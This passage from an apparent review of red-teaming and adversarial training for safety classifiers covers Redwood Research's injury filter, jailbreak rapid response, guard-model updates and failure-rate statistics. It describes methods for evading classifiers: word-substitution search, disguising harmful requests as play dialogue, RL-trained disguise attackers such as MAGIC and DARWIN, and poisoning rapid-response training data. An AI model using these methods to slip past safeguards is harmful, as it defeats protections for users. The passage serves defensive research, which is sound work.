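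Hill-climbing is a search method that makes one small change at a time and keeps the changes that help. A greedy version always takes the change with the best immediate effect. Suppose an attacker begins with "The knife cut his arm", clicks on "cut", and sees this hypothetical menu:

| Replacement | New score | Still an injury? |
|---|---|---|
| missed | 0.02 | no |
| found | 0.15 | yes |
| caught | 0.31 | yes |
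| slashed | 0.95 | yes |

A program that used only the score would choose "missed", but then the classifier would be right to pass the sentence, because nobody is hurt. A person sees this at once, skips to "found", and clicks on the next word.

In symbols, let N(x) be all the texts that the menus can produce from text x with one replacement or insertion. Let h(x) be 1 if the attacker judges that x still describes an injury, and 0 if not. An attacker who always took the best acceptable suggestion would follow the rule

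$$x_{t+1} = \underset{x' \in N(x_t),\; h(x')=1}{\arg\min}\; s(x')$$

The software calculates s, and the person supplies h. Ziegler told Filan that if the team had had a model that could judge h, it should have used that model as the classifier.

Greedy search can get stuck when every single-word replacement would raise the score or remove the injury, even though changing two words together would work. A person can get past this by rewriting a whole phrase and accepting a worse score for a while. It was therefore important to the search that contractors could type freely, and the one session the paper records in detail shows several such rewrites.

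### One attack, minute by minute

The session took 23 minutes and targeted the classifier trained on story excerpts and manual attacks. At the start, a character with binoculars has lost sight of a possible survivor among rubble, and the completion mentions having to search over a hundred bodies in one building.

| Time | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Starting snippet | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | Suggested words near the start, with a few manual edits to fit | 0.27 |
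| 3:42 | Many suggested words in the prompt and the completion | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | A new clause, typed by hand | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Many suggestions at the end of the completion | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | The ending rewritten by hand | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | More suggestions at the end | 0.0034 |
| 3:49 | A small cut, made by hand | 0.0026 |
| 3:50 | A longer completion, using both methods | 0.002 |

The tool's first suggestions replaced the binoculars with a rifle. That made little sense for somebody who wanted a closer look, so the attacker had the character look through the rifle's scope. Typically, as here, the tool found a word that lowered the score and the attacker repaired the story around it.

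The suggested words lowered the score the most. They cut it from 0.11 to 0.0059 between 3:42 and 3:46, a factor of almost 19, and from 0.072 to 0.0034 between 3:46 and 3:48, a factor of 21. Two of the manual edits raised it. The new clause at 3:42, about hoping to find a survivor, raised the score from 0.066 to 0.11. The rewritten ending at 3:46, in which somebody had clearly lived through an attack, raised it twelvefold, from 0.0059 to 0.072.

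The next suggestions removed the attack again, and the completion instead had a wanderer smuggling someone towards a border. The attacker had apparently tried to make the story more coherent or its violence plainer, then had to give up most of that gain to lower the score.

The snippet first passed the 0.05 cut-off at 3:46. Only the final version, which scored 0.002, was below the threshold of about 0.0021 that the team would have used to filter text with this classifier.

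By then the bodies had become "mummified", and the wanderer had no clear connection to them. The completion still mentions a hundred dead people, but a strict reader could question whether such old deaths count as a new injury. The attacker had found each replacement acceptable, but together the replacements had greatly changed the original story.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, measured how well people preserve meaning in this kind of search. They asked 43 crowdworkers to change words in film reviews until a classifier mistook praise for criticism or the reverse. The workers saw highlighted words and a live score but got no suggestions, and they could not add or delete words. They fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, after 10.9 queries on average, whereas some automated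 attacks needed thousands.

However, independent readers found that only 58% of the successful rewrites still expressed the original opinion, compared with 93% for TextFooler, a program that swaps in words of similar meaning. When the researchers had let the workers change words without regard to meaning or grammar, 86% of the attempts had succeeded. Asking people to preserve the meaning made the task much harder, and many of them still failed to preserve it. Redwood had a similar problem, as its separate labellers called only 62% of the tool-assisted training snippets injurious.

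### What other tools reveal about the parts

Contractors found attacks faster with Redwood's tool than without it, but nobody knows which part helped. The paper compared the complete tool with no tool, and Redwood Research wrote that it had not analysed the effect of the highlighting or any other individual feature. In the logged session, much of the attacker's progress seems to have come from the replacement menu. However, the team picked out the steps it found interesting, and one session cannot show how the same attacker would have done without the yellow highlights.

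Highlighting for attackers was already a few years old. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, built an interface for writers of Quizbowl, a quiz in which players may interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. (Eric Wallace later led the 20-round experiment described earlier.) As a writer typed, the interface displayed the model's top five guesses, the point at which it first got the answer right, and the words that had led it there. For one of the target models, the highlighting used the quantity

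$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}\cdot v_i$$

where f is the model's output and vᵢ the embedding of word i. This estimates how much the prediction depends on having the word in the text at all. Redwood's measure ignores direction and picks out places where the score is sensitive to change.

The interface offered no replacements, so writers had to think of their own. In an example about the composer Brahms, the writer names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answers correctly. The writer replaces the name with Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, and the model answers Chopin. When the title of a piece leads the model to Brahms again, the writer translates the title into German.

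In total, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. One neural network's accuracy fell from 54.1% on regular questions to 32.4% on questions written against a different system. A sample of the new questions was no harder for people, who answered 89.7% of them correctly, compared with 84.2% of standard ones, and did so earlier in the question. In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing "stock" clues they had not realised were common. The highlighting sometimes failed, though. In one session, a writer repeatedly changed the highlighted words without fooling the model, then gave up.

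Wallace and colleagues did not compare their writers' speed with that of people working without the interface. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) compares individual aids, which neither project did. Workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and earned a bonus for each one that a strong question-answering model got wrong. A second model could suggest a question, which the worker could use, edit or reject, and in some conditions it also suggested the answer. The researchers randomly assigned workers to twenty conditions, collected 2,000 confirmed examples in each, and had three other people check every question.

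The table compares unaided attackers with four conditions in which the assistant had learned from earlier adversarial questions. "Hardest first" means the assistant began with the questions the target model did worst on.

| Help for the attacker | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Median time per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s |
| Suggested questions, most likely first | 54.2 s | 3.09% | 2,458 s |
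| Suggested questions, hardest first | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 1,262 s |
| Suggested questions and answers, most likely first | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 988 s |
| Suggested questions and answers, hardest first | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s |

Suggested questions alone halved the time per success. Sorting them by difficulty made each question slower to write but nearly halved the time per success again, because many more of the questions succeeded. When the assistant also suggested answers, each success took 11 minutes instead of 81. Redwood's menu was sorted on the same principle, with the lowest-scoring words at the top. The effect may not have been the same size for Redwood, because its tool suggested single words and Bartolo and colleagues' assistant suggested whole questions.

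Faster attacks did not always make better training data. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new model on the questions from each condition. On the hardest adversarial test, the model trained on unaided attacks had an F1 of 26.9, against 30.3 for the model from the condition with the least time per success. But on a group of outside datasets, the model trained on unaided attacks scored 58.8, the best result of all twenty conditions, while the other scored 55.2. Suggestions may steer writers towards weaknesses that the assistant has already learned to find. A team that judged a tool only by time per success would miss this effect on the training data.

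Later tools show attackers more information or give them more control over the model. The quiz-writing interface in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) also shows live answers from several models and the passages that prompted them. In *Targeted Data Generation* (2023), a user starts from a group of known errors, asks GPT-3 for similar sentences, and retrains the model during the session to keep finding new mistakes. Redwood Research retrained its classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. Many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and Redwood thought that retraining after many small batches might have forced them to look for others.

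## Automated attacks: paraphrasing and trained attackers

Even with the rewriting tool, a person had to work on each attack. A language model can write hundreds of variants in the time a person needs to write one, so it could supply far more training data, as long as the variants are still harmful. Between its manual and tool-assisted rounds, Redwood used OpenAI's GPT-3 to paraphrase attacks that people had found. The team also tried to train a language model to find new attacks by itself, without success. Developers of guard models have since tried both ideas again and avoided some of the problems.

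### From one attack to ten paraphrases

Ziegler and colleagues wrote a prompt that showed GPT-3 four sample passages, each followed by a paraphrase. They instructed the model to change the names and details, keep the key events, and preserve any implication of injury in the last sentence. In one sample, a narrator fires at Alice and then at Bob and reports success each time. The paraphrase describes two men hiding near a house, a shot, and a goal achieved, which showed GPT-3 how to imply an injury without stating it.

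The team then put each snippet from the manual round through the same procedure:

1. GPT-3 wrote many paraphrases of the snippet.
2. The classifier scored them, and the team discarded every paraphrase that it already caught.
3. GPT-3 wrote more until 5 to 10 paraphrases had got past the classifier.
4. Human labellers read these survivors, and the team retrained the classifier on them.

Paraphrasing with GPT-3 produced about eight new snippets for each manual one, but labellers found injuries in only 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 46% of the manual snippets. The paraphrases still supplied almost four times as many injurious examples as people had written by hand. GPT-3 saved people the work of writing, but they still had to read nearly five paraphrases for every injurious one they found.

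More than half of the manual snippets were harmless to begin with, and a faithful paraphrase of a harmless snippet is also harmless, so the 21% doesn't measure how often GPT-3 preserved an injury. If all the injuries came from injurious originals, and each original had about the same number of paraphrases, about 46% of the surviving paraphrases of injurious snippets still described an injury.

Even that figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the classifier removed many of the faithful paraphrases. Suppose GPT-3 writes 100 paraphrases of an injurious snippet and 80 of them keep the injury. If the classifier catches 60 of those 80 and correctly passes the 20 harmless ones, 40 paraphrases survive. Half of the survivors are harmless, although GPT-3 lost the injury in only a fifth of the paraphrases it wrote. The exaggeration grows as the classifier improves, as does the problem of human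 attackers' labelling mistakes.

GPT-3 certainly lost some injuries, though. Implied injuries are especially easy to lose because they can depend on a single detail that looks unimportant. Even one of the four sample paraphrases is muddled. In the original passage, a thrown blade kills a man, while in the paraphrase he deflects the blade with his sword, "but it was deadly all the same".

### Rapid response to new attacks

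A company whose chatbot is under attack may not have time to label thousands of paraphrases. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a faster way to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot past its safeguards. The company watches for jailbreaks that succeed, has a language model write many similar ones (a step called proliferation), and retrains its safety classifier on them.

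Proliferation keeps the style of an observed jailbreak but changes the request, whereas Redwood's paraphrases kept the events of a story and changed the wording. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes a similar one around a different harmful request. Nobody needs to label the result from scratch, because the request was already known to be harmful.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six published attack methods on three chatbots. They assumed that the company had seen only one successful example of each method, and used Llama-3.1-70B to write 1,000 variants per method. They then fine-tuned a classifier, Llama-Guard-2-8B, on the variants together with harmless messages from real users. The success rate of new attacks by the same methods fell by 99.6% on average. For altered versions of the attacks, such as ones with an extra layer of disguise, it fell by 93.6%.

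The researchers set the new threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before, so a lower threshold doesn't explain the improvement. They noted that the classifier probably hadn't been trained on this collection of harmless messages before, so some of its success in letting them through came from adapting to the collection.

The number of variants mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them. When the researchers filled the training set with repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, 12% of attacks succeeded, counting both familiar and altered ones. With 1,000 variants per method, about 1.3% succeeded. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants cut the success rate by about 40%, but some stronger models produced less effective training data than weaker ones.

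Another defence used a language model to write text-matching rules from the same variants. It worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered ones, probably because the rules matched details of the wording.

The altered attacks still belonged to the six methods the classifier had trained on, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle an entirely new method. The test attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the system might exploit it.

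Rapid response also relies on the company noticing successful jailbreaks soon after they happen. In Christiano's terms, it is a method for low-stakes settings. Peng and colleagues accepted that it may be inadequate on its own if a single answer can cause serious harm. It would work better against misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, since the company could intervene partway through.

### Updating classifiers in production

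In 2025, Anthropic listed "a range of rapid response options" among the safeguards for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the wider approach is to make jailbreaks harder, detect those that succeed, and improve the defences over time, with classifiers trained on synthetic data.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese security company Sangfor, gives the most detailed account of such updates in a commercial product. It describes a system that has updated Sangfor's guard model since April 2026. When the guard misses a new kind of attack, security staff confirm the problem and collect at least 30 examples. Language models work out rules for rewriting ordinary requests in the same style, then apply them to requests that Sangfor has already labelled harmful or harmless. The labels still hold after the rewriting, so the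 guard learns that the style alone is not a reason to block. If the problem is a new harmful topic, the models write both harmful and harmless requests about it, such as a request for help with gambling and a request for help to stop.

Each update starts with about 4,000 new examples, and the deployed guard classifies each one eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard misclassifies even once or is uncertain about, and only some of the easy ones. It then trains a fresh model on the examples kept from this and all earlier updates. The new model goes into service if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat.

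An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

Keeping some easy examples in the training data was important. For requests about gambling, a guard trained only on the difficult examples had an F1 of 90.1, and one also trained on some of the easy ones reached 98.6. Kaushik and colleagues similarly found that models usually do better when their training data includes failed attacks as well as successful ones.

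The guard also needed a separate update for each threat. Five updates aimed at other threats raised its F1 on requests disguised in mathematical notation only from 58 to 69. The sixth update, aimed at these requests, raised it to 97. That update also raised the score from 77 to 92 on a separate test set built from a published attack that the system had not trained on.

Sangfor still has people confirm each new threat, but the guard in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates itself whenever a prompt looks very different from its training data. It needed a median of only two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack, and its median F1 on ordinary prompts was still 85% after the final updates. However, a harmful prompt that looks ordinary doesn't trigger an update. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation, it detected nothing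 unusual and never updated, and its F1 on one of them was 18.8.

Human confirmation also gives some protection against sabotage. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers who plant corrupted examples in a rapid-response system can make the retrained classifier block harmless messages or miss harmful ones, even when only 1% of its training data derives from those examples.

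### Why Redwood's trained attacker failed

Paraphrasing and proliferation both start from an existing attack. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted a language model that could find new attacks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Ideally, the reward would go to snippets that describe an injury but get a low score from the classifier. A program can easily check the score, but only people could reliably check for an injury.

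As a substitute, the team trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for snippets on which they disagreed. If their scores for a snippet x are s₁(x) and s₂(x), a simple reward of this kind is

$$r(x) = \lvert s_1(x) - s_2(x) \rvert$$

When two classifiers disagree strongly, at least one of them must be wrong, but the attacker's reward doesn't depend on which. Suppose they give a sentence scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the attacker's reward is 0.8. If the sentence describes a stabbing, the second classifier has missed an injury and the attacker has found something useful. If it describes somebody slicing bread, the first classifier has raised a false alarm.

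In practice, the attacker often produced false alarms. It also suffered from mode collapse, meaning it kept writing much the same thing. This is common in reinforcement learning, because once a model has found one way to earn a high reward, training does little to make it try others. The team did not measure these problems rigorously and thought future attempts might do better.

### Can an attacker know better than the classifier?

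Ziegler's remark to Filan that a model able to judge injuries should have been the classifier applies to automated attackers in general. Ziegler and colleagues argued that a developer can't rely on an attacker to know better than the best available classifier, because there would be some way to extract the attacker's knowledge and build a better classifier from it.

This is a good argument when developers can run their best classifier on every message. In practice, a company may be able to run only a small one. A larger model that is too slow or expensive to check every message can still label a few thousand training examples, which is the same division of work that Redwood had planned for its human overseers. As the argument says, the larger model's knowledge can be extracted, and training on these labels transfers it to the smaller classifier.

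*BARRED* (2026) gives some evidence that this works. It generates examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, then has several language models debate whether each label is right. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on these examples, matched or beat much larger frontier models on four tasks. The training labels were apparently better than those a large model gives when it simply classifies a text. Removing the debate made the data worse, so the extra computation spent on checking seems to have helped.

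Developers can also train a classifier on a larger model's explanations. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write short explanations of why 1,000 prompts were harmful or harmless, then trained Llama-Guard-3-8B to write such an explanation before giving its verdict. On prompts that disguised their purpose, the trained classifier caught 92.1% of the harmful ones, up from 51.3%. It also wrongly flagged 142 harmless prompts, up from 34. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show that it was better than Llama-Guard-3-8B at judging prompts. Half of the training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably made the test easier.

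The argument also leaves out that an attacker can know where a text came from, even if it is no better than the classifier at judging harm. Suppose a program takes a request that people have labelled harmful and disguises it as dialogue from a play. The program doesn't have to work out whether the dialogue is harmful, because it began with a harmful request, whereas the classifier receives only the dialogue.

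This works only if the disguise preserves the request, and a rewrite can easily lose the harmful content, as Redwood's paraphrases show. But a second model can compare the original with the disguised text and check whether the request is the same in both. This should be easier than judging the disguised text alone, and a model can be good at it without being a better safety classifier.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning have become much more effective with this kind of check. *DARWIN* tests MAGIC, a 2026 system that trains a small language model to disguise harmful requests. With up to 60 attempts per request, MAGIC got 82.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, past the guard model Qwen3Guard. An attempt counted only if a separate model judged that the original request was still there. Redwood's failure in 2022 therefore did not show that trained attackers could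 never work.

The argument still holds for harms that no available judge can recognise. If the people or models that label the original requests miss a kind of harm, the attacker starts from the wrong label and retraining teaches the classifier the same mistake. Rando and colleagues' warning about filters that share their judge's blind spots applies here too. Automated training can make a classifier agree with its judge on a much wider range of texts, but somebody still has to find out where the judge is wrong.

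### Guard models trained against automated attackers

Several recent projects alternate between training the attacker and training the guard model. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), a generator writes new examples in several languages, and the guard trains on the ones it got wrong. The generator then trains on pairs of its own examples, learning to produce more of the kind that cause errors. A penalty keeps the generator close to the original language model, because it could otherwise learn to fool the guard with nonsense.

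*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) trains the generator with reinforcement learning and uses a small model to select the difficult examples, which reduces the compute needed.

Other projects prompt the generator instead of training it. In *Fence* (2026), a generator alters harmless sample texts to test the limits of a guard, while a second model tries to tell the generated texts from real ones. Feedback from the second model makes the generated texts more realistic, but that model does not check whether they break the guard's rules, so it cannot catch wrong labels.

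*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open-source models to increase the variety of generated examples. Each model generates harmful examples along with harmless ones that closely resemble them.

*DARWIN*, published in July 2026, goes furthest in measuring the benefit of continuing the contest between attacker and defender. Its attacker's collection of disguise strategies grows from 50 to 200 during training. The attacker's language model stays fixed because, the researchers argue, retraining it repeatedly would be expensive and could make it forget strategies that used to work.

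The guard starts as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and trains for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker takes requests with known labels and gets up to 20 attempts to disguise each one so that the guard misclassifies it. It stops at the first success, or keeps the last attempt if all of them fail. Another model discards any disguised version that has changed the task or the correct label. The guard then trains to reduce

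$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G_\theta(\tilde{x}), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here x is the original request, x̃ is its disguised version and y is the label they share. G is the guard, with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The weight λ is set to 1 so that plain and disguised requests count equally, which is meant to keep the guard from getting worse at classifying plain ones. The first part resembles the formula of Mądry and colleagues, but it uses whatever the attacker finds in 20 attempts instead of the worst possible change to each input.

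The attacker also disguises harmless requests. Each round uses 500 examples, of which 450 are harmless, and half of those are disguised. When the disguised harmless requests were left out, the guard caught more harmful prompts but also blocked many more harmless ones. The share of harmless questions about sensitive subjects that it let through fell from 80% to 59%, and to 25% when all harmless requests were left out.

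The researchers tested the finished guard on nine public collections of harmful prompts. It caught 95.0% on average, compared with 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, the best of the existing guards they tested. They also trained several variants on the same amount of data to find out which parts of the method mattered.

| Guard | Harmful prompts caught, on average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before this training | 84.7% |
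| Trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Trained on fresh attacks, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Trained on fresh attacks, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Attacker keeps growing, but without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

Training once on a fixed set of attacks gave almost half of the total improvement. Generating fresh attacks against each new version of the guard, using the same 200 strategies, added 2.9 points, and letting the attacker develop alongside the guard added another 2.5. A team with little money could therefore get much of the benefit from a single large batch of attacks.

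These averages come from fixed prompts, and a guard can do well on those while offering little protection against someone who keeps trying. Before this training, Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the requests in HarmBench as written. When *DARWIN*'s attacker could disguise them and try up to 60 times, it got 99.7% of them past the same guard, after 2.7 attempts on average.

The researchers also kept some families of attack out of training entirely and used them to test successive versions of the guard. These attacks were fixed too, so they did not adapt to the guard's responses. They got past an early version 54% of the time and the final version 26%. When the attacker used in training was limited to its first 50 strategies, the final figure was 49%, so adding strategies helped the guard against kinds of attack it had not been trained on.

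## Failure rate: what ordinary test data can and cannot show

Most of the text a safety classifier reads comes from people who aren't trying to fool it. The simplest test of reliability is to run the classifier on a large sample of such text and count the harmful items it lets through. Redwood did this with all four of its injury classifiers: the baseline, trained only on story excerpts, and three also trained on attacks. They made too few mistakes for the test to show much difference between them.

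### Choosing the threshold

The failure rate depends on the threshold, so Ziegler and colleagues first decided how much story quality they were willing to lose. They then used the lowest threshold that kept the bottom of the 95% confidence interval above 48% on their test of readers' preferences, where 50% means no loss.

Asking readers about every threshold for every classifier would have taken too long, so the team collected one set of judgements and reused it:

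1. For each prompt, the unfiltered generator wrote between 4 and 100 pairs of completions.
2. Readers chose the better completion in each pair. A win counted as one point and a tie as half a point.
3. For any classifier and threshold, the team kept only the completions that would have passed and averaged their points.
4. It then averaged over prompts. If none of a prompt's completions passed, the prompt counted as zero, because the filtered system would have produced nothing.

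For a threshold t and N prompts, the estimated quality is

$$\tilde{Q}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\text{points won by prompt } n\text{'s completions that score below } t}{\text{number of those completions}}$$

Suppose a prompt has four pairs of completions, and five of the eight completions pass. If those five won two comparisons, lost two and tied one, the prompt's quality is 2.5/5, or 50%.

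Violent scenes needed more pairs because few of their completions pass, meaning they score below a very strict threshold of 0.0007. If a share r of a prompt's completions passes, the team used log(0.1)/log(1 − r) pairs, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 100. When r is 5%, this gives 45 pairs.

This procedure gave thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021. The team then checked them directly by filtering completions for 5,000 prompts and asking readers to compare each with an unfiltered one. The preference rates for the filtered completions were between 49.2% and 49.6%, each with a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so any loss of quality was probably smaller than 1.5 points.

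The classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets at these thresholds, sometimes for no obvious reason. One blocked a sentence about a large red button on the back of a truck, in a scene about detecting dangerous chemicals. During actual filtering, the classifiers rejected 50–60% of the generator's completions, because violent scenes required repeated attempts. Ziegler and colleagues credited much of their classifiers' reliability to the strict thresholds, and said that others would have to test whether such thresholds would also be acceptable for open-ended writing tasks.

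### A test on 100,033 new snippets

For the main test, the team drew 100,033 new snippets without its search rules for finding violence. Labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them. The classifier trained on story excerpts and manual attacks missed three of these snippets, and each of the other classifiers missed two.

The nine misses involve only four different snippets, and the researchers called just one of the four clearly injurious. In that snippet, a narrator is content not to die forgotten, and a woman sighs, "Not like Alex." Only the final classifier, trained on all three kinds of attack, caught it. But that classifier missed a snippet in which someone tells a man called Logan that he didn't look so good last time, though he may only have been drunk. All four classifiers missed a comment about somebody's past life, which technically implies a death. In the remaining snippet, the prompt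 mentions a cut arm and the completion suggests that somebody will have to stay for a few nights.

Nobody reading these would think the filter had failed badly. On a narrower definition of injury, the final classifier might have missed none and the baseline one. The labellers could also have overlooked injuries. Each classifier passed more than 70,000 snippets that they had called harmless, and if two of those implied an injury, a count of two misses would double. When misses are this rare, labelling errors can affect the measured failure rate as much as the classifier's own errors.

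### From missed injuries to a failure rate

A user of the story writer sees only the sentences that pass, so the failure rate they experience is the share of those sentences that describe an injury, not the share of injuries missed. Two of the roughly 72,700 snippets the baseline passed described an injury, a rate of 2.8 per 100,000. But this calculation gives too little weight to violent scenes.

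For a prompt x, let a(x) be the chance that a completion passes the filter, and f(x) the chance that it passes and also describes an injury. The system keeps trying until a completion passes, so a share f(x)/a(x) of its outputs for that prompt are failures. Each prompt leads to one output, however many attempts it takes. The system's failure rate is therefore the average over prompts:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{f(x)}{a(x)}\right]$$

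The test set contains only one completion per prompt, and most completions of a violent prompt don't pass the classifier, so the test set can understate the system's failure rate. Suppose there are only two prompts. Every completion of the calm one passes, and none describes an injury. Only one in ten completions of the violent one passes, and 1% of those describe an injury. The system outputs one passing completion for each prompt, so its failure rate is 0.5%. In a test set with 1,000 completions of each prompt, 1,100 would pass, including one failure, so the measured rate would be about 0.09%.

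Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each prompt the weight w(x) = 1/a(x). They estimated a(x) by generating 100 more completions of the prompt and counting how many passed. With cᵢ equal to 1 if labellers found an injury in snippet i and 0 if they didn't, the estimator is

$$\hat{F} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{accepted}} w(x_i)\,c_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{accepted}} w(x_i)}$$

Both sums run over accepted completions only. The formula in the paper omits this restriction, but the reported rates make sense only with it. A completion passes with probability a(x), and the weight cancels that probability, so every prompt counts equally on average. In the example, the failure gets a weight of 10. The 1,000 calm snippets have a total weight of 1,000, and so do the 100 violent ones that passed, so the estimate is 10/2,000, the correct 0.5%.

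| Classifier | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets blocked | Failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| Manual attacks added | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| Tool-assisted rewrites added (final) | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The intervals overlap almost completely, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that they are probably too narrow. The team calculated them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing prompts at random from the test set many times and recalculating the rate each time. Bootstrapping can only redraw failures already in the sample. The weights ranged from 1 to 100 and should add up to about 100,000, so one missed injury on a prompt with a weight of 100 would add about 100 failures per 100,000, more than 30 times the baseline's whole estimate. The test included no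 such failure, so the intervals don't account for the possibility that some exist.

### How much two misses can prove

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had not affected performance on ordinary text. Their data can rule out severe damage but not much else.

The standard exact method for a proportion, the Clopper–Pearson interval, takes in every true rate that would not make the observed count too surprising. For two misses in 2,447, the upper end is the rate p at which two or fewer misses would happen only 2.5% of the time:

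$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{2447}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{2447-k} = 0.025$$

The observed miss rate is 0.08%, and the interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The lower end is the rate at which two or more misses would happen only 2.5% of the time. This interval and the sample sizes below are calculated from the paper's results and do not appear in the paper. The upper end is about 30 times the lower one, so the results are compatible with adversarial training having cut the miss rate to a fifth or multiplied it by five.

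No result for the final classifier could have demonstrated an improvement over the baseline. All four classifiers read the same snippets, so a comparison between two of them depends on the snippets that only one of them missed. The baseline missed two snippets, so the best possible result for the final classifier was to miss none. But two equally good classifiers that differed on two snippets would produce a gap that large half the time. In the actual test, the baseline and the final classifier each missed one snippet that the other caught.

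Serious damage would have been visible, since the final classifier would have missed about 24 injuries if training on attacks had raised the miss rate to 1%. The team also compared the classifiers at higher thresholds, up to 0.1, where all of them miss more injuries, which gives the comparison more data. The classifiers with more adversarial training did not look noticeably worse there either. This is better evidence that training on attacks did no harm than the two misses are, and it fits the earlier finding of Kaushik and colleagues that keeping plenty of ordinary data in the training set prevents most of the damage.

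Even a flawless result would prove less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a classifier that passed about 73,000 snippets, a perfect score would only show that the failure rate was probably below 4 in 100,000, a limit higher than the baseline's estimated rate. To be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in the 300 million outputs the system would write in use, people would have to check 900 million outputs and find no failures.

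Comparing two classifiers takes large samples too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of accepted texts needed for each classifier is roughly

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1+p_2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Suppose adversarial training halved the failure rate from 3.0 to 1.5 in 100,000. Detecting this would take about 1.6 million accepted texts per classifier, more than 20 times as many as in Redwood's test. These would include about 47 failures for the baseline and 24 for the adversarially trained classifier. To confirm that the final classifier's rate of 2.2 was really lower than the baseline's 3.0, the team would have needed about 6.4 million. The uneven weights would increase both sample sizes.

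Comparing two classifiers on the same texts wouldn't require people to label all of those texts. A text that both classifiers pass or both block doesn't affect the difference between their failure rates, so people need to label only the texts that exactly one classifier passed. This shortcut doesn't help measure the failure rate itself.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that future projects could measure very low failure rates with adaptive multilevel splitting, a technique that grew out of research on particle transmission in 1951. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks:

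1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score how close each one comes to causing a failure.
2. Keep the top tenth, and call the lowest score among them the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the point of failure.

If s(x) is the score, L₀ = −∞, and the levels L₁, L₂ and so on rise to the point of failure L_K, then

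$$P(\text{failure}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(x)\ge L_k \mid s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

Each factor is about one tenth, so nine stages are enough for a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers' exact methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, taking about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations.

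The method needs a score that rises gradually towards failure and enough random steps for the copies to spread out. Both are hard to arrange for an injury classifier. Text has no obvious equivalent of a tiny random step, and most of the surviving copies would soon be harmless sentences unless a person checked their meaning, as in Redwood's rewriting tool.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

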